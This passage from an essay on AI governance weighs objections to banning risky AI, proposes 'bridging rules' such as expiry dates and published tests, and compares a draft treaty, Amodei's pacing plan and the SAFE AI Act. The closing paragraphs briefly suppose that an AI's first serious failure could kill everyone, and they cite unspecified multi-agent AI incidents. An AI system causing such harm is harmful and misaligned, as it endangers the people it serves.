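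Voluntary restraint, however, leaves the companies in charge. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) welcomes Amodei's point that commercial incentives can make AI more dangerous but asks whether the industry should police itself. He notes that Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. In a letter to the US Senate, which ARI (2026) published in September, a coalition of advocacy groups asks Congress to let the government, "not AI companies", set binding safety standards. This proposal answers the complaint about "we" by naming the government, but it also raises Thiel's worry again.

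### Why not put survival first?

Someone might answer these objections by saying that survival matters more than freedom, progress or friendship, and should win whenever they conflict. Salamon accepts that this may sometimes be the best course. But she sees large costs, which she explains using tyranny as her example:

- The risk of tyranny rises more than necessary, because it is hard for campaigners who have put freedom second to care properly about protecting it.
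- People who hate tyranny become opponents. Some will attack good arguments about the danger along with the ban, which makes it harder for everyone to learn how serious the danger is.
- Campaigners who also love freedom cannot put their whole heart into the work. They have less energy for it and think about it less clearly.
- People who want power for its own sake can use safety as a cover story. Campaigners may mistake them for allies and help them gain control, even though they do not understand the danger or care about it.

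These drawbacks matter even to someone who cares only about survival, because a campaign that makes needless enemies and empowers careless people is less likely to prevent extinction. Salamon gives no historical case of a safety campaign that failed this way. Someone who thought extinction nearly certain might accept all four drawbacks, but they are much harder to dismiss if the risk is 10% or 12%.

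One reader argued that rules of thumb offer no protection, because they sometimes fail and a single failure could let AI kill everyone. Another answered that passwords also sometimes fail but still make accounts safer. The first reader was unconvinced, since a password would not stop a dangerous AI. But "always put survival first" is also a rule of thumb, and it can fail in the ways Salamon describes.

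### How bridging rules work

Salamon instead proposes looking for bridging rules. One such rule lets honesty give way to kindness in a white lie, but only in small matters. In Judaism, the principle of *pikuach nefesh* requires people to break the Sabbath, and many other religious rules, if doing so might save a life. Someone who drives a patient to hospital on a Saturday has not rejected the Sabbath, and other observant people can see that. Some bridging rules add duties instead of exceptions. The leader of a country may send soldiers to war, but must honour the dead, provide for the disabled and avoid wasting lives.

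A commenter on the essay suggests that a bridging rule for an AI pause should also make it obvious when somebody has hijacked the cause. A good free-speech organisation can defend a person's right to say something stupid without coming to endorse it, because its members remember the organisation's purpose. Supporters of a pause would need an equally clear line to tell when a government was using the pause to gain unrelated powers.

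Salamon regards Grace's essay as a successful piece of bridging, and suspects that this is a large part of why it changed the discussion. Before it appeared in late 2022, she says, people around her mostly would not discuss slowing AI down. They found it hard to reconcile not building AI with their beliefs that murder and totalitarianism are wrong and that people should not pick fights with friends at AI companies. Grace connected the idea to ordinary choices such as declining a job, and showed that large numbers of people can coordinate without a central authority. For instance, hardly anyone wears Victorian clothes in the street, although many people find them attractive and no law forbids it.

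### Four bridging rules for a ban

Salamon does not write any bridging rules for the ten-percent rule, but the objections suggest some:

| Bridging rule | What supporters of a ban concede | What opponents concede |
|---|---|---|
| The ban expires after five years unless lawmakers renew it | It may end before the danger does | Nobody builds during those years |
| A published test determines when the ban ends | They cannot demand more evidence later | Nobody builds until the technology passes |
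| The enforcer may inspect and close only listed kinds of facility, answers to a court and may not build the technology itself | Some cheats may escape | Some central control must exist |
| Safer life-saving uses remain legal | Related research continues | The most powerful version has to wait |

An expiry date on the ban is the simplest protection against tyranny and against the ban becoming permanent through neglect. But companies could stockpile equipment and start building on the day the ban ended. A published test reduces this problem if lawmakers have to keep renewing the ban until the technology passes.

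Lawmakers could use the ten-percent rule's own condition to decide when to impose and lift a ban. Taken literally, though, the condition could switch the ban on and off whenever one or two experts changed their minds. Lawmakers could avoid this by imposing the ban when most experts put the risk above 10% and lifting it only when most put it below 5%. This would please people who think 10% is far too lenient, but everyone else would wait longer for the technology.

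The limits on the enforcer are meant to address the objections from Thiel and Marinos. They also stop a government from building what it has forbidden companies to build. But because of these limits, a developer could hide work in a kind of building that inspectors had no right to enter.

The exemption for life-saving uses resembles the rule that people may break the Sabbath to save a life. But breaking the Sabbath normally endangers nobody, while the technology in the running example would expose everyone to a 12% risk of death. Exempting that technology would cancel the ban, so the exemption has to be limited to safer ways of saving lives, such as narrow AI for drug research. It will not satisfy patients whom only the dangerous version could save.

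### What governments and companies have proposed

The draft treaty's main aim is to stop foreign rivals, which none of the four bridging rules does. It is also the closest thing to a worldwide ten-percent rule, since its drafters argue that even a 10% chance of extinction is unacceptable. Countries that signed would have to put any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) into monitored facilities. Inspectors would check what the chips were doing, and countries would protect whistleblowers and offer them asylum. The treaty would leave existing AI in use and exempt specific applications such as self-driving cars.

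It would let countries sabotage, seize or bomb the equipment of anyone trying to build superintelligence, but normally only after trying measures such as sanctions. They could not use such an attack to annex territory or change a government. They would also have to state publicly what would make them stop, and stop once those conditions were met.

The treaty has no expiry date. The drafters suggest conditions for lifting the restrictions, such as a record of solving safety problems over several years, but leave the details open. A conference would review the treaty every three years, but only an Executive Council could amend it. The council would begin with two members, the United States and China, each with a veto. Either could therefore keep the ban in force forever, block an inspection of its own laboratories, or prevent the council from condemning its attacks on others. A country could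 leave with a year's notice, but it would have to give up its large groups of chips and could still face attack if it tried to build superintelligence. People who fear central control have good reason to dislike these provisions. The drafters would reply that it is safer for two rivals to be able to check on each other than to race.

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable" and proposes a slower pace instead. It recommends laws based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, independent evaluators working inside companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing development at the frontier. In September, Amodei had also called for cooperating with China on safety while keeping export controls on it.

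According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, the speed limit would legally require a company to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait. It also postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, as Lotz (2026) reported on November 30 in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

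Amodei also objects to the idea behind a fixed threshold, that AI is a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a set probability of disaster. He thinks developers can make the risk very small by building carefully. He is right to warn against treating today's estimate as permanent, but the ten-percent rule allows for changes, since experts can lower their estimates when developers become more careful. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, without really arguing, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

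Anthropic's lobbying has drawn sharper criticism. In October *Politico* published a draft bill that the company had been circulating to lawmakers. The bill would let the government block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). The draft therefore covers far smaller harms than Salamon's rule, which concerns extinction. But Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the bill could make it legally harder than it is now to stop the release of a dangerous model, and could prevent stronger laws later.

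The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress, goes further than voluntary pacing. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), published by the AI policy publication Transformer, it would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models harm third parties without being told to. The government could also limit how fast AI capabilities grow, but most of the measures would not take effect for 18 months.

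| Objection | Draft treaty | Amodei's plan | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tyranny | Partly met: it limits the use of force, but two governments hold the vetoes | Mostly met: development stays with companies | Partly met: stronger state laws survive, but officials work inside companies |
| Lost progress | Partly met: existing and narrow AI continue | Mostly met: development continues more slowly | Mostly met: development continues, perhaps with speed limits |
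| Making enemies of other minds | Partly met: the main rivals share control, and people keep using existing AI | Partly met: it seeks cooperation with China but keeps export controls | Mostly met: it regulates AI without forbidding it |
| Foreign rivals | Mostly met, if the US and China both join | Not met without an agreement with China | Not met |
| "We" names nobody | Met: a council and a technical body | Met: companies, evaluators and governments | Met: a Commerce Department regulator |

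Amodei's plan and the SAFE AI Act answer the objections about progress largely because neither is a ban. Under either, a company could keep working even if most experts put the risk at 12%, as long as it satisfied the regulators.

Other American proposals differ on how widely to spread power. The draft described in Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) would let the federal government block models but would also override state AI laws. The coalition behind ARI's letter wants Congress to set a minimum that states can exceed, which would prevent one national authority from having the only say. A bipartisan draft described in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) does include a time limit, but it restrains the states rather than the federal government, overriding state laws for three years. Restrictions on AI can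 also draw support from both parties, as the proposal in the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) has.

### Does agreement have to wait for visible harm?

One reader told Salamon that societies turned against cigarettes and leaded petrol only after enormous visible damage, and he doubted that bridging rules would help. In his view, people disagree about the same evidence, and the evidence of harm from AI is not yet undeniable. Companies also have much to gain from a dangerous product, while the harm is spread over voters who have little reason to study it. He thought persuasion was more likely to work, and pointed to campaigns that got genetically modified crops restricted in many countries without clear scientific evidence of harm. But he expected everyone in the discussion to dislike such tactics.

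Salamon conceded that she should not have expected a consensus, but said it is also hard to find even individuals who will speak up for the ten-percent rule. She suspected that this had not been true of leaded petrol, and she did not remember it being true of the ozone layer in the late 1980s. If she is right, bridging rules could make more people willing to speak, but legislators would still face companies with a lot of money at stake.

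The mirror-bacteria warning supports both of them. The scientists behind it agreed before anyone came to harm, but no large industry opposed them and they were willing to give up their own work. Another of Salamon's readers argued that people will not believe AI experts who give a 10% chance of extinction while those experts keep building AI and making fortunes from it.

Harm far short of extinction may be enough to move legislators. The coalition's September 2026 letter to the Senate cites that summer's "wave of multi-agent AI incidents" and several whistleblowers' accounts as reasons to act. This gives some hope for technologies that fail in small ways before they fail completely. But the reader who hoped to control AI through its chips expected governments to need a serious scare first, and saw a high chance that the first one would kill everyone.
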